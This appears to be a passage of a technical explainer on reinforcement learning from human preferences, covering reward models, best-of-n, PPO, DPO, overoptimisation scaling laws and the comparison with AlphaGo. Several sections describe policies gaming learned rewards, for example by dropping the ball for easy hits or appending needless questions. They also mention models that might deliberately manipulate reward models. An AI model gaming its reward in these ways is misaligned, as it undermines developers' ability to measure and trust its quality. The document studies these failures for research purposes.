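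They solved this by starting with demonstrations from an expert game tester. The policy first learned to imitate the tester, then improved through reinforcement learning on a reward model trained from comparisons. In most runs, a program with access to the true score supplied the comparisons, up to 6,800 per game. A person would need about nine hours to make that many.

Combining demonstrations with comparisons beat pure imitation in at least seven of nine games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons without demonstrations led to no progress. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

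The table shows whether the policies also beat the person they had learned from. It gives the expert's average score beside that of policies trained with the full set of the program's comparisons, plus extra ones in which the expert's clips automatically counted as better than the beginner policy's.

| Game | Human expert | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | −8 | 19 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 |
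| Breakout | 38 | 85 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 |
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 |

Ibarz and colleagues claim superhuman results only for Pong and Enduro. Breakout scores varied a great deal between runs. The expert played all three games poorly, losing at Pong by eight points on average and never using the standard Breakout trick of tunnelling behind the wall. In Enduro, the demonstrations held the policy back. In the six games the expert played well, the policies reached about 72% of the expert's score in Private Eye and less than half of it in the other five.

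The researchers repeated the experiment with human contractors, whose feedback worked about as well as the program's in most games. In some games, though, the contractors taught a different goal from the one the score measures. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised dying, which does not lower the official score, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The policy sometimes dropped the ball because the restart gave it an easy hit.

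Ibarz and colleagues attribute this to the contractors' attempts to reward useful steps towards the goal, as a coach might. A human pupil would understand that the point of hitting the ball is to win, but the policy had only the reward model to guide it.

### Outdoing the best demonstration

A reward model that learns what makes one attempt better than another might also indicate what would be better than all of them. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) based a method called T-REX on this idea in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. T-REX starts from demonstrations ranked from worst to best, all of which may be poor.

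Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrator acts correctly, so a clumsy demonstration leads to a reward that favors clumsy behavior. T-REX instead uses the Bradley-Terry loss to learn a reward that explains the ranking of the demonstrations. It then trains a policy on that reward without further human input.

For the robot tasks, Brown and colleagues used between 9 and 40 ranked runs, depending on the task and on how poor they wanted the demonstrations to be. They cut random 50-step fragments from the runs and assumed that a fragment from a better run was the better fragment. This assumption is often false for a particular pair, but it let them make 5,000 training pairs from those runs, and the errors partly averaged out. Across robot tasks and Atari games, the trained policies often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration.

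The robot demonstrations came not from people but from a program that the researchers had stopped partway through training, and they ranked its runs by the true reward. The result shows that a learner can do better than the ranked examples it learns from when the ranking is correct, and Brown and colleagues report that the method tolerates a good deal of error in the ranking. These experiments leave open how well people would rank such runs.

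Going beyond the examples is also risky, because the trend may not continue. Suppose an office has brewed ten cups, each with a little more coffee than the last, and each tasted better. A reward model trained on these cups would learn that more coffee is better. That rule works for the eleventh cup, but by the fiftieth the coffee would be too strong.

Three of the same researchers then asked when such a gamble is safe. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, prove that a policy trained on a learned reward will beat the average demonstration if

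J(best) − J(demonstrations) > ε_Φ + 2 × ε_max / (1 − γ)

J is a policy's expected total reward under the true reward, so the left side is how far the demonstrations fall short of the best possible behaviour. On the right, ε_max is the largest error the learned reward makes in any situation, and γ, a number slightly below 1, is how much each reward counts relative to one a step earlier. ε_Φ measures how much the trained policy's behaviour differs from the best policy's in the features the reward depends on.

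The right side of the formula is an upper limit on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one. If the demonstrations fall short by more than that, the trained policy must be better than them.

For example, suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, so the total discounted reward is at most 100. The second term on the right is 2 if the learned reward is never wrong by more than 0.01, and 20 if it can be wrong by 0.1. With the larger error, even if ε_Φ is zero, the guarantee covers only demonstrations that fall more than 20 points short of the best.

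Weak demonstrators are therefore the easiest to outdo, which fits the Atari table. A near-perfect demonstrator is hard to beat because a small error in the learned reward cancels out the little room for improvement. The condition also depends on the largest error in any situation, including those the policy may never enter, so a policy can easily beat its demonstrators without meeting it.

The judge's own skill at the task does not appear in the formula, and it matters only if it affects how accurate the learned reward is. This is a precise version of the hope behind RLHF, but all the difficulty is now in keeping ε_max small. If people consistently prefer something that isn't better, the learned reward has the same error, and the guarantee weakens or disappears.

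Brown and colleagues also developed D-REX, which doesn't need a human ranking. It first trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations, then makes the policy worse by replacing some of its actions with random ones. A run with 75% random actions is presumably worse than a run with 25%, so D-REX can rank the runs automatically and pass the ranking to T-REX.

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. It scored 973 on the Half-Cheetah robot, where the best demonstration scored 188, and 7,220 in the game Beam Rider, where the best demonstration scored 2,216. It failed on Pong, where the best demonstration won by 14 points and the trained policy lost by an average of 9.5. In Qbert, it scored 22,544 to the best demonstration's 850 by exploiting a known flaw in the game that gives nearly unlimited points. These figures are the best of three training runs for each task, and the demonstrators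 were again half-trained programs.

*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that in more complex tasks, adding randomness may not make performance steadily worse, in which case the automatic ranking would be wrong. It adds that T-REX and D-REX both train a policy on a fixed reward, so the policy can end up in situations that the demonstrations never covered, the same problem that caused the Pong rallies.

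### From single moments to whole movements

The reward models described so far score each moment separately and add up the scores. This works for running, where every instant of fast movement is good, but not for a double backflip. Halfway through the second rotation, the robot can be in the same position as halfway through the first, so a score based only on the current position can't distinguish one flip from two.

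*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) replaced this with a reward model built on the transformer, the type of network behind language models. The model scores each moment in light of what came before and gives some moments more weight than others. Kim and colleagues argue that people judge clips this way too, since a single striking event, such as a fall, can decide which clip they prefer. With this model, Hopper learned double backflips from 300 human comparisons, but it failed to learn them with a standard reward model.

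They also tested the new reward model on standard benchmarks, making the comparisons themselves. The largest gain came in mazes that a simulated robot had to cross, where policies averaged 20 points when trained on the older kind of reward model, 49 on the new kind, and 59 on the true reward. The older kind did noticeably better with comparisons generated by a program than with human ones. Researchers who test only on generated comparisons can therefore overestimate how well a method works with human ones. Many of the results above, including most of those in the Atari table, used generated comparisons.

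Nearly all of this work stayed in simulation, but Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, got a real 220-gram drone to fly continuous vertical loops. They trained the policy in a simulator, where one person gave 1,000 usable answers about pairs of 1.25-second clips. The whole process took 4 hours and 43 minutes. The same person then chose which saved version of the policy to fly, and the researchers loaded it onto the drone without further training.

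Merk and colleagues also changed the Bradley-Terry formula to account for uncertainty, which they measured by the spread of scores from five reward models trained together. The more the scores for two clips differed from model to model, the closer the predicted preference moved to 50%. During training, the policy received a bonus for trying things the models scored differently, which steered it towards clips worth asking people about.

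They measured the benefit using comparisons generated by a hand-written reward. The new method reached 88% of the score of a policy trained directly on that reward, and the standard method reached 55%. These are averages of three runs, which varied widely.

The person who compared the clips had also written that reward, yet their choices matched it on only 60.7% of the pairs, excluding ties. Random choices would have matched it on half. Merk and colleagues conclude that people judge a manoeuvre by its smoothness, timing and overall impression, which are hard to put into a formula. That is probably part of the explanation, but with only one judge, some of the disagreement may be ordinary inconsistency. In the summary studies, even two trained labellers comparing the same pair disagreed about a quarter of the time.

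The drone also learned a vertical figure-eight for which nobody had written a reward, and flew it on the real hardware too. The experiment shows that a person can teach a manoeuvre without flying it, though it doesn't take a machine past human ability, since skilled pilots can fly loops. A judge watching a clip can see the shape of the path but not how fast the drone's body is rotating or how much energy it uses, so comparisons of this kind can't teach a drone to save its battery.

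## Training a model against the learned reward

Developers can use a reward model to get better answers from a language model without training it further. They have the language model write several answers to the same prompt, score each one with the reward model and keep the highest-scoring one. This method, called *best-of-n*, is also the simplest illustration of how a model can outdo the examples it learned from.

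### Keeping the best of several attempts

A model trained to imitate people of varying skill produces outputs that vary in quality too. In best-of-n sampling, the model generates n outputs for the same prompt, and a reward model trained on human preferences selects the one it scores highest.

On average, the best of n attempts scores higher than n/(n + 1) of everything the machine would propose. This is because n random points divide a line into n + 1 gaps of equal average length, and only one gap lies above the highest point. So the best of four attempts beats an average of 80% of the machine's usual output, and the best of 64 beats about 98.5%.

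If the scores track quality, the chosen outputs are better than most of the demonstrations, even though the model only learned to imitate them. They may even be better than the best demonstration, because the model can combine strengths from different demonstrations, such as one labeller's accuracy and another's clear style.

Picking the best of several outputs changes how probable each output is. *KL divergence* measures the size of that change relative to the *reference model*, which is the model the developers started from. It is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of

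log(probability under the new policy / probability under the reference model)

with natural logarithms. For best-of-n, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. The very best output becomes n times as probable, which explains the log n. Other outputs gain less or become rarer, and this lowers the average by (n − 1)/n.

| Attempts (n) | Average share of outputs beaten | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
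| 8 | 88.9% | 1.2 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.2 |
| 512 | 99.8% | 5.2 |

Stiennon and colleagues describe best-of-n as a mildly optimised policy that requires no training. But the model has to generate n answers for every question, and each doubling of n helps less than the one before.

Selecting among a model's attempts also can't yield a correct answer if none of them is correct. If a model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, 64 attempts include at least one correct answer in 47% of cases. If it answers correctly once in a million attempts, that falls to about 0.006%.

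### What the training rewards

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so that a single attempt is usually a good one. Stiennon and colleagues trained their summarising model on this reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the output and r is the reward model's score. π(y|x) and π_ref(y|x) are the output's probabilities under the policy and the reference model. β sets the strength of the second term, known as the *KL penalty* because its average is β times the KL divergence. With β at 0.05, an output that is ten times as probable under the policy as under the reference model loses about 0.12 points.

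Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from writing nearly the same thing every time, so the policy keeps trying alternatives. It also keeps the policy's summaries similar to those the reward model saw in training, where the reward model's scores are most reliable.

To raise this reward, they used an algorithm called *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO). In outline, it repeats four steps:

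1. The policy writes outputs for a batch of prompts, one token at a time.
2. The reward model scores each finished output, and the training procedure subtracts the KL penalty.
3. Another network, the *value function*, estimates from the unfinished text what the reward will be. If the output does better than the estimate, the procedure makes its tokens more probable. If it does worse, the procedure makes them less probable.
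4. The procedure limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version, then starts again with fresh outputs.

The value function is useful because the model receives only one score, at the end of a summary, with no indication of which words raised or lowered it. Stiennon and colleagues started theirs as a copy of the reward model and kept it in a separate network from the policy, so that its updates could not damage the policy early in training. Training their larger model this way took the equivalent of about 320 days on one graphics processor.

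That model finished with a KL divergence of 14, so a summary it writes is typically about 1.2 million (e^14) times as probable as it was before training. For a summary of 40 tokens, this requires each token to become only about 1.4 times as probable.

PPO also moves a model further from its starting point than best-of-n does for the same improvement in its output. Stiennon and colleagues compared policies from the two methods that had the same average reward. Labellers found their summaries about equally good, but the PPO policy had the larger KL divergence.

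### How a rare output becomes the usual one

The best possible policy for this reward has an exact formula:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best, rewrite the average reward of any policy π as

β × log Z(x) − β × KL(π from π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so no other policy can do better.

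In this example, a model gives one of three answers to a prompt. Answer A is poor and common, B is somewhat better, and C is excellent but appears only once in a hundred attempts. The calculation below sets β to 0.5.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.09 | 1 | 7.4 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
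| C | 0.01 | 3 | 403 | 4.03 | 0.72 |

The model now gives C, the excellent answer, nearly three times out of four, and its average reward rises from 0.12 to 2.28. If its demonstrations were as mixed as its earlier answers, 99 in 100 of them were worse than C. Imitation alone would have left the model giving C one time in a hundred.

C's probability depends heavily on β, the strength of the penalty. It rises to only 4% when β is 2, to 15% when β is 1, and to 99.6% when β is 0.25.

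The same arithmetic magnifies the reward model's mistakes. With β at 0.5, each extra point of reward multiplies an output's probability relative to the others by 7.4. If C is a terrible answer that the reward model overrates, training will make C the model's usual answer.

### Outputs the starting model never produces

If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, the new probability is also zero, however high the reward. Language models give every text at least a tiny probability, so in practice the problem is whether the model ever produces the answer during training.

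For example, suppose there is a fourth answer, D, with a probability of one in a trillion and a reward of 20. According to the formula, the ideal policy would give D almost every time, because exp(20/0.5) is about 2 × 10^17. But PPO learns only from outputs that the policy writes, and in a million attempts at the starting probabilities, the chance of seeing D once is one in a million. The labellers wouldn't have seen anything like D either, so the reward model would have had no comparisons showing that D deserves 20 points.

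Training can still reach rare answers if it rewards partial progress. If a proof takes six steps and the policy gets each one right 10% of the time, it completes the whole proof about once in a million attempts. But if proofs with a correct first step score higher, about ten attempts are enough to find an example to reinforce. Once the first step is common, the second is equally easy to find.

This works only if the people making the comparisons can recognise a good first step. Otherwise developers need demonstrations, which Ibarz and colleagues used for Montezuma's Revenge. The comparison with Go and chess programs raises the question of whether many small improvements can add up to a strategy that no person knows.

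### Training without a separate reward model

The formula for the best policy also works backwards. Anyone who knows a policy's probabilities before and after training can calculate which rewards would have produced the change:

r(x, y) = β × log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β × log Z(x)

In the three-answer example, the first term comes to about −0.86 for A, 0.14 for B and 2.14 for C. Each value is about 0.86 lower than the original reward (0, 1 and 3), so the gaps between them are the same. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on those gaps, so the Z(x) term, which is the same for every answer to a prompt, cancels out.

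*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), introduced in 2023, takes advantage of this. It puts β × log(π/π_ref) into the Bradley-Terry loss where the reward model's score would normally go. Training on the comparisons then changes the policy directly, raising the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. Developers don't need to train a separate reward model or have the policy write new answers, which makes DPO much simpler than PPO.

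A reward model learns from the same comparisons that could be used to train the policy directly, so it adds no information about people's preferences. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that training with or without a separate reward model leads to the same policy under ideal conditions. One condition is that the policies and reward models can represent exactly the same set of rewards. Yet they cite several cases in which using a reward model worked better, and they set out to explain why.

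### Whether rewards are easier to learn than policies

Swamy and colleagues returned to summarising Reddit posts. They trained policies with DPO on a fixed set of human comparisons. They also trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same language model. A policy then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair for another round of DPO. Both approaches used DPO, so only the data differed.

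The summaries from the reward-model approach won more often when GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, judged them. The approach even improved a policy already trained with DPO on the human comparisons, without any new human judgements. The gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points as the researchers reduced the number of comparisons.

They then tested several possible explanations for the gap. It remained when both methods trained for the same number of steps, so extra training didn't cause it. Nearly tripling the number of posts made almost no difference, which suggests that the new summaries didn't help simply by giving the training procedure more data. The reward model also still helped when all the comparisons came from a single policy, so its benefit didn't depend on a wide variety of data.

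Swamy and colleagues suggest instead that a good reward is often simpler to learn than a good policy. In their example of a maze, a reward model only has to learn that a good route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to learn which way to turn at every junction. If they are right, training with a reward model first finds a simple reward that fits the comparisons, then searches only among policies that do well on it, whereas DPO has to search among all policies.

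If this is right, the advantage should disappear on tasks where judging is no simpler than producing. They tried two:

- **Two-word summaries.** Such short outputs require almost no planning, so writing one should be about as simple as judging one. The reward model raised the win rate by about one percentage point at most.
- **Copying a hidden reference.** Here the score was ROUGE-L, which roughly counts how many of a summary's words appear in the same order in a human-written one. To judge by this standard, a model has to know the human-written summary, and then it could simply write it out. The reward model brought no improvement.

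In the second test, another round of ordinary DPO still raised the score slightly, so the policies hadn't reached the maximum. The first test is weaker evidence, because two-word summaries may be too short for any method to do much better than another. GPT-4o, rather than people, judged the main results, and all the tests were on summarisation. Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against their hypothesis than against the others.

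A policy trained with DPO can also serve as a judge, because its probabilities imply a reward for every answer. Such implicit reward models often rank answers less accurately than separate reward models. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) dispute some researchers' suggestion that this is because implicit reward models have to learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them.

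Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can learn to tell correct answers from wrong ones without learning to write correct ones reliably. It can score every correct answer at least δ points above every wrong one while its total probability of writing a correct answer grows by no more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ at 1 and β at 0.5, that factor is 7.4. A policy that started out writing a correct answer once in a billion attempts could therefore rank every pair of correct and wrong answers properly while still writing a correct one only about seven times in a billion.

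They confirmed this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Such a route is quick to check but can be extremely hard to find in a large network. They trained a small language model on pairs of routes, one valid and one not. On new pairs, the implicit reward model picked the valid route 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model. But none of the routes the same model generated were valid.

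The researchers think the judgements are weaker because implicit reward models depend too heavily on exact wording. Training such a model to score an answer higher may leave the score of a paraphrase unchanged, or even lower it. In tests with six language models, implicit reward models did worse than separate reward models on paraphrased or translated answers, but did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

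This weakens part of Swamy and colleagues' account, which also attributes the poorer judgements to the difficulty of learning to produce answers. It doesn't account for their finding that new summaries and a reward model can improve a policy after DPO. The Hamiltonian-cycle result also shows that a model can learn to recognise success without getting any closer to achieving it. A model that judges answers well can learn to produce good ones only by searching through attempts, and a search through that model's attempts would have found none to reward.

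### When the score rises and quality falls

Training against a learned reward goes wrong if it continues for long enough. Stiennon and colleagues demonstrated this by training policies against an early version of their reward model with progressively weaker KL penalties. Lowering the penalty coefficient β from 0.10 to 0.05 raised the KL divergence from 3.8 to 19, and their most extreme policy reached about 250. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones.

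Labellers liked the summaries more after light training of the model, but less after heavier training, even though the reward model predicted that they would like them more. Eventually, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with people's choices. This is *overoptimisation*, in which training raises the learned reward while true quality falls.

The reward models made many errors that a policy could exploit. One forum in the data was for embarrassing stories, so summaries of its posts should not have asked for advice. When the researchers added "What should I do?" to the end of human-written summaries, the smaller of their final reward models scored the altered version higher about two thirds of the time. The larger one did so only about a quarter of the time, but it did worse on another test, where it scored a post's title repeated twice above the title alone in about 42% of cases.

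Both reward models also favoured longer summaries. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the larger model scored the shorter version higher about two thirds of the time, while other people preferred it about three quarters of the time.

Such errors do little harm when a reward model only ranks ordinary summaries, which seldom contain these flaws. If a policy happens to add the unnecessary question during training, however, it gets a higher score and learns to add the question more often.

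### Measuring the decline

Tracking overoptimisation with human labellers takes a huge number of comparisons, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. They treated its scores as the truth and trained smaller reward models on its comparisons. They could then optimise a policy against a small reward model and use the large one to measure the policy's true score at every stage.

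They describe the results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. The change in true score, starting from 0, follows

- d × (a − b × d) for best-of-n
- d × (a − b × log d) for reinforcement learning

The constant a determines how fast quality improves at first, and b determines how strongly the errors offset that improvement. Both constants can differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

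For reinforcement learning, the true score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where it equals b × d. The table below uses made-up constants, a = 1 and b = 0.4, to show the shape of the curve.

| KL divergence | d | Change in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.8 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.0 |

With these constants, quality peaks at a KL divergence of about 20, and by 150 the policy is no better than it was at the start. Stopping at 5 gives about 85% of the possible gain, so stopping too soon loses much less quality than stopping far too late.

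For best-of-n, the peak is at d = a/(2b). With the made-up values a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 attempts. Choosing from more attempts would make the chosen answer worse on average.

Gao and colleagues distinguish two ways a learned score can mislead. The simpler one is random error. If quality and error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, an answer that scores two points above average is on average only one point better, and the other point is error. Quality therefore rises less than the score, but picking a higher score still brings higher quality, so random error of this kind can't explain why quality eventually falls.

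They attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. A rule such as "longer is better" can hold for every answer in that data but fail for other answers.

Larger reward models were less prone to this, and b shrank steadily as model size increased. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons was beneficial, but training on the same ones four times was not.

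The size of the policy mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. They compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The larger policy started out better and gained less from training, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one's. They warn that the formulas may fail for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which theirs could not.

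DPO is also prone to overoptimization, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern for DPO and similar methods, with quality judged by the language model GPT-4. The formula that describes overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these results well. Correcting for length during training did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

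### How far the remedies help

The KL penalty is the most common precaution, but Gao and colleagues found that it did little more than stopping training early would. At any given KL divergence, policies trained with the penalty had about the same true score as those trained without it. The policies trained with the penalty had higher learned scores, so it widened the gap between learned and true scores. The researchers add that this result may depend on the details of their training setup.

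Even if the penalty only slows optimization, it is useful when the developer knows when to apply it. The reward model's score can't show this, because it keeps rising after quality has peaked. Someone has to check the policy's outputs independently, as Stiennon and colleagues did by asking labellers to compare them.

Developers can also collect fresh comparisons during training, which prevented the loopholes in Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiments. Gao and colleagues estimate from their formula that splitting training into k equal rounds, with a new reward model trained for each, should raise the final true score by b × d × log k. With the made-up constants above and d at 4.5, four rounds would raise the gain from 1.8 to about 4.3.

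This prediction assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added together. Gao and colleagues say it must fail beyond some number of rounds. For b to stay the same, later comparisons must also be as reliable as earlier ones. That is doubtful if the summaries become so good that labellers struggle to distinguish them, as they did after reinforcement learning in the 2020 study.

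Developers can also train several reward models and trust a score only when the models agree. One model may overrate a strange answer, but the others are less likely to make the same random mistake. This helps less with a preference that the labellers share, because every reward model learns it from their comparisons. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites earlier work in which such ensembles reduced overoptimisation, including a 2023 study whose title states that they "do not eliminate" it.

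In their own experiments, they measured how much additional comparisons help. As in the 2022 study, a large reward model replaced people, this time one with 70 billion parameters. It supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons to reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 128 new prompts, there were 8,192 answers to choose from. The researchers recorded the highest true score that best-of-n could reach before overoptimisation set in.

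That peak grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. The pattern held when the exact formula for the best policy, applied to the same answers, replaced best-of-n. It also held with enough added noise to reverse about a third of the comparisons. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well as √(log M), but M and √M fitted much worse.

Aouad and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. Imagine that the true quality of possible answers follows a bell curve, and that comparing some answers reveals nothing about the others. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, so the best a developer can do is pick the best of those. They prove that the average improvement can't exceed

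σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence the developer allows and p is the share of answers that are relevant to the prompt. If every answer is relevant, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit from about 3.8 standard deviations to 5.2. Five hundred times as much labelling therefore raises the limit by only 37%.

The formula also suggests how hard to train. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so K should grow in step with log M. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies raising the KL divergence by only about 0.7. Raising it further brings no more benefit and risks overoptimisation.

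The model is a simplification, because real reward models generalize from one answer to others. The researchers also chose among existing answers instead of training a policy, and they say tests with human preferences and policy training are still to come.

In both the 2022 and the 2026 experiments, the large reward model's judgements were correct by definition, so the measured decline comes only from the differences between its judgements and those of the smaller reward models. Gao and colleagues point out that real training has another source of error, because labellers sometimes choose an output that only appears to be what they want.

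## The comparison with Go and chess programs

Bowman compares RLHF to the techniques behind superhuman Go programs, which also learned by trial and error from a reward and came to play moves that nobody had shown them. But their reward came from the rules of Go, whereas RLHF uses a reward model that only estimates what people prefer. Whether RLHF can repeat their success depends on how much this difference matters.

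### How AlphaGo learned

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can check every continuation. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. A stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

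Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained the first version in three stages:

1. **Imitation.** A network studied 30 million positions from an online Go server and learned to predict the human player's next move. On positions it hadn't seen, it was right 57% of the time.
2. **Self-play.** A copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself. It received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing for any move along the way. Training made all its moves in a won game more probable and all its moves in a lost game less probable. The resulting network beat the imitator in more than 80% of their games.
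3. **Judging positions.** A separate *value network* learned to predict who would win from a given position.

The result of a game is a crude measure of how good each move was. If the program wins despite a blunder, training makes the blunder more probable along with the good moves. Over many games, though, blunders occur more often in losses than in wins, so training makes them less probable overall.

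The researchers first trained the value network on complete human games. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share a result, so the network memorised games instead of learning to evaluate positions. Its error on new games was about twice its error on the games it had trained on. Training on one position from each of 30 million self-play games almost eliminated this difference.

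During a match, AlphaGo also looks ahead. It plays out thousands of possible continuations, and at each step it follows the move with the highest value of

average result so far + c × P / (1 + N)

Here P is the probability the imitation network assigns to the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c is the same for every move in the position. The search therefore starts with moves a person would probably play, then shifts towards those that lead to good positions. To judge a position, it averages the value network's prediction with the result of a quick simulated game. When the search ends, the program plays the move it tried most often.

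The search worked better when the imitation network proposed moves than when the stronger self-play network did. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people choose varied promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

### Move 37

AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game against Lee became famous. A Go player quoted by Google Arts & Culture says the move went against all conventional teaching, and that AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a person would choose it.

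The search formula can still give such a move a chance. Suppose the imitation network gives another move a probability of 30%. After the search has tried that move 3,000 times, its bonus is c × 0.3/3,001, slightly less than the untried move's bonus of c × 0.0001. If the two moves otherwise look equally good, the search now tries the unlikely one. But the program will play it only if it keeps leading to better positions than the alternatives. Bailey concludes in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the move must have had a very high estimated value to overcome its low probability.

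This version of AlphaGo had started by imitating human games, so the player quoted above is only partly right to credit the move to its freedom from human tradition. Those games influenced which moves the search tried first, but the value network, which helped choose between those moves, had learned from the results of self-play.

### Learning without human games

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind removed human games from the training in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). Their new program, AlphaGo Zero, started with the rules of Go and a network that initially played at random. The network predicted both the next move and the winner.

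AlphaGo Zero simulated 1,600 continuations before each move in its practice games. The network then learned to predict the moves chosen by the search and the winner of the game. AlphaGo Zero therefore also learned by imitation, but it imitated its own play after looking ahead, which was stronger than the network's play without search. The improved network then made the next search stronger. Developers of language models could do something similar by choosing the best of several answers and training the model to imitate it.

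AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, or about 19 a second. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. A larger version trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier program, by 89 games to 11. Master had started from human games, but it also used hand-written features, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of the human games.

A closer test used a second network with the same design, trained only on human games. It predicted professional players' moves 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero's network. Yet AlphaGo Zero was the better player within 24 hours of starting to train. The paper's tables also show that AlphaGo Zero predicted the winners of professional games more accurately, although its main text states the opposite.

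AlphaGo Zero's superhuman play depended on both a well-trained network and a search that did a great deal of calculation before each move. Without the search, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. With it, the rating was 5,185.

AlphaZero, the next program, applied the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) notes that chess programs were already superhuman but took a lot of human work to adapt to another game. AlphaZero needed only the rules of each game.

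People can learn to recognise some of what such a program has discovered. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for chess concepts that seemed to be missing from human games. They showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, then let them study AlphaZero's moves. On new positions, the grandmasters chose the same moves as AlphaZero more often than before. Four players are too few to measure the effect well, but people can evidently become better judges of a program's moves with the program's help.

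### Matching the parts

| Go programs | RLHF | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Human games | Demonstrations | AlphaGo Zero managed without them, while language models also pretrain on human text |
| Result of a game | Score from the reward model | The result is exact, and the score is an estimate |
| Self-play | Sampling answers to prompts | The opponent improves, and the prompts don't |

The most important difference is how much work it takes to judge a result. Checking who won a game of Go takes almost no work, so AlphaGo's developers could use the results of 30 million games. Stiennon and colleagues had 64,832 comparisons of summaries, each made by a person.

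Developers can also use a game's exact result to check whether training is still working. During AlphaGo Zero's training, a new version of the network played 400 games against the best version so far and replaced it only if the new one won more than 55% of them. RLHF has no such test built in, so developers have to ask human judges again.

Self-play also keeps the practice difficult. When a beginner plays a grandmaster, the grandmaster wins, and the result hardly depends on which moves either player chooses. A program playing a recent version of itself wins about half the time, so small improvements in its play affect the results. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes the program as learning from the strongest player in the world, AlphaGo itself.

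A reward model becomes more demanding only if developers collect new comparisons between better outputs, which labellers find harder to judge.

### Go trained on human opinion

In *RLHF is just barely RL*, Karpathy imagines training AlphaGo the way developers train chatbots. People would look at two Go positions at a time and choose the one they liked better. After perhaps 100,000 comparisons, a reward model would learn to predict their choices, and the program would learn to reach positions that the reward model scored highly.

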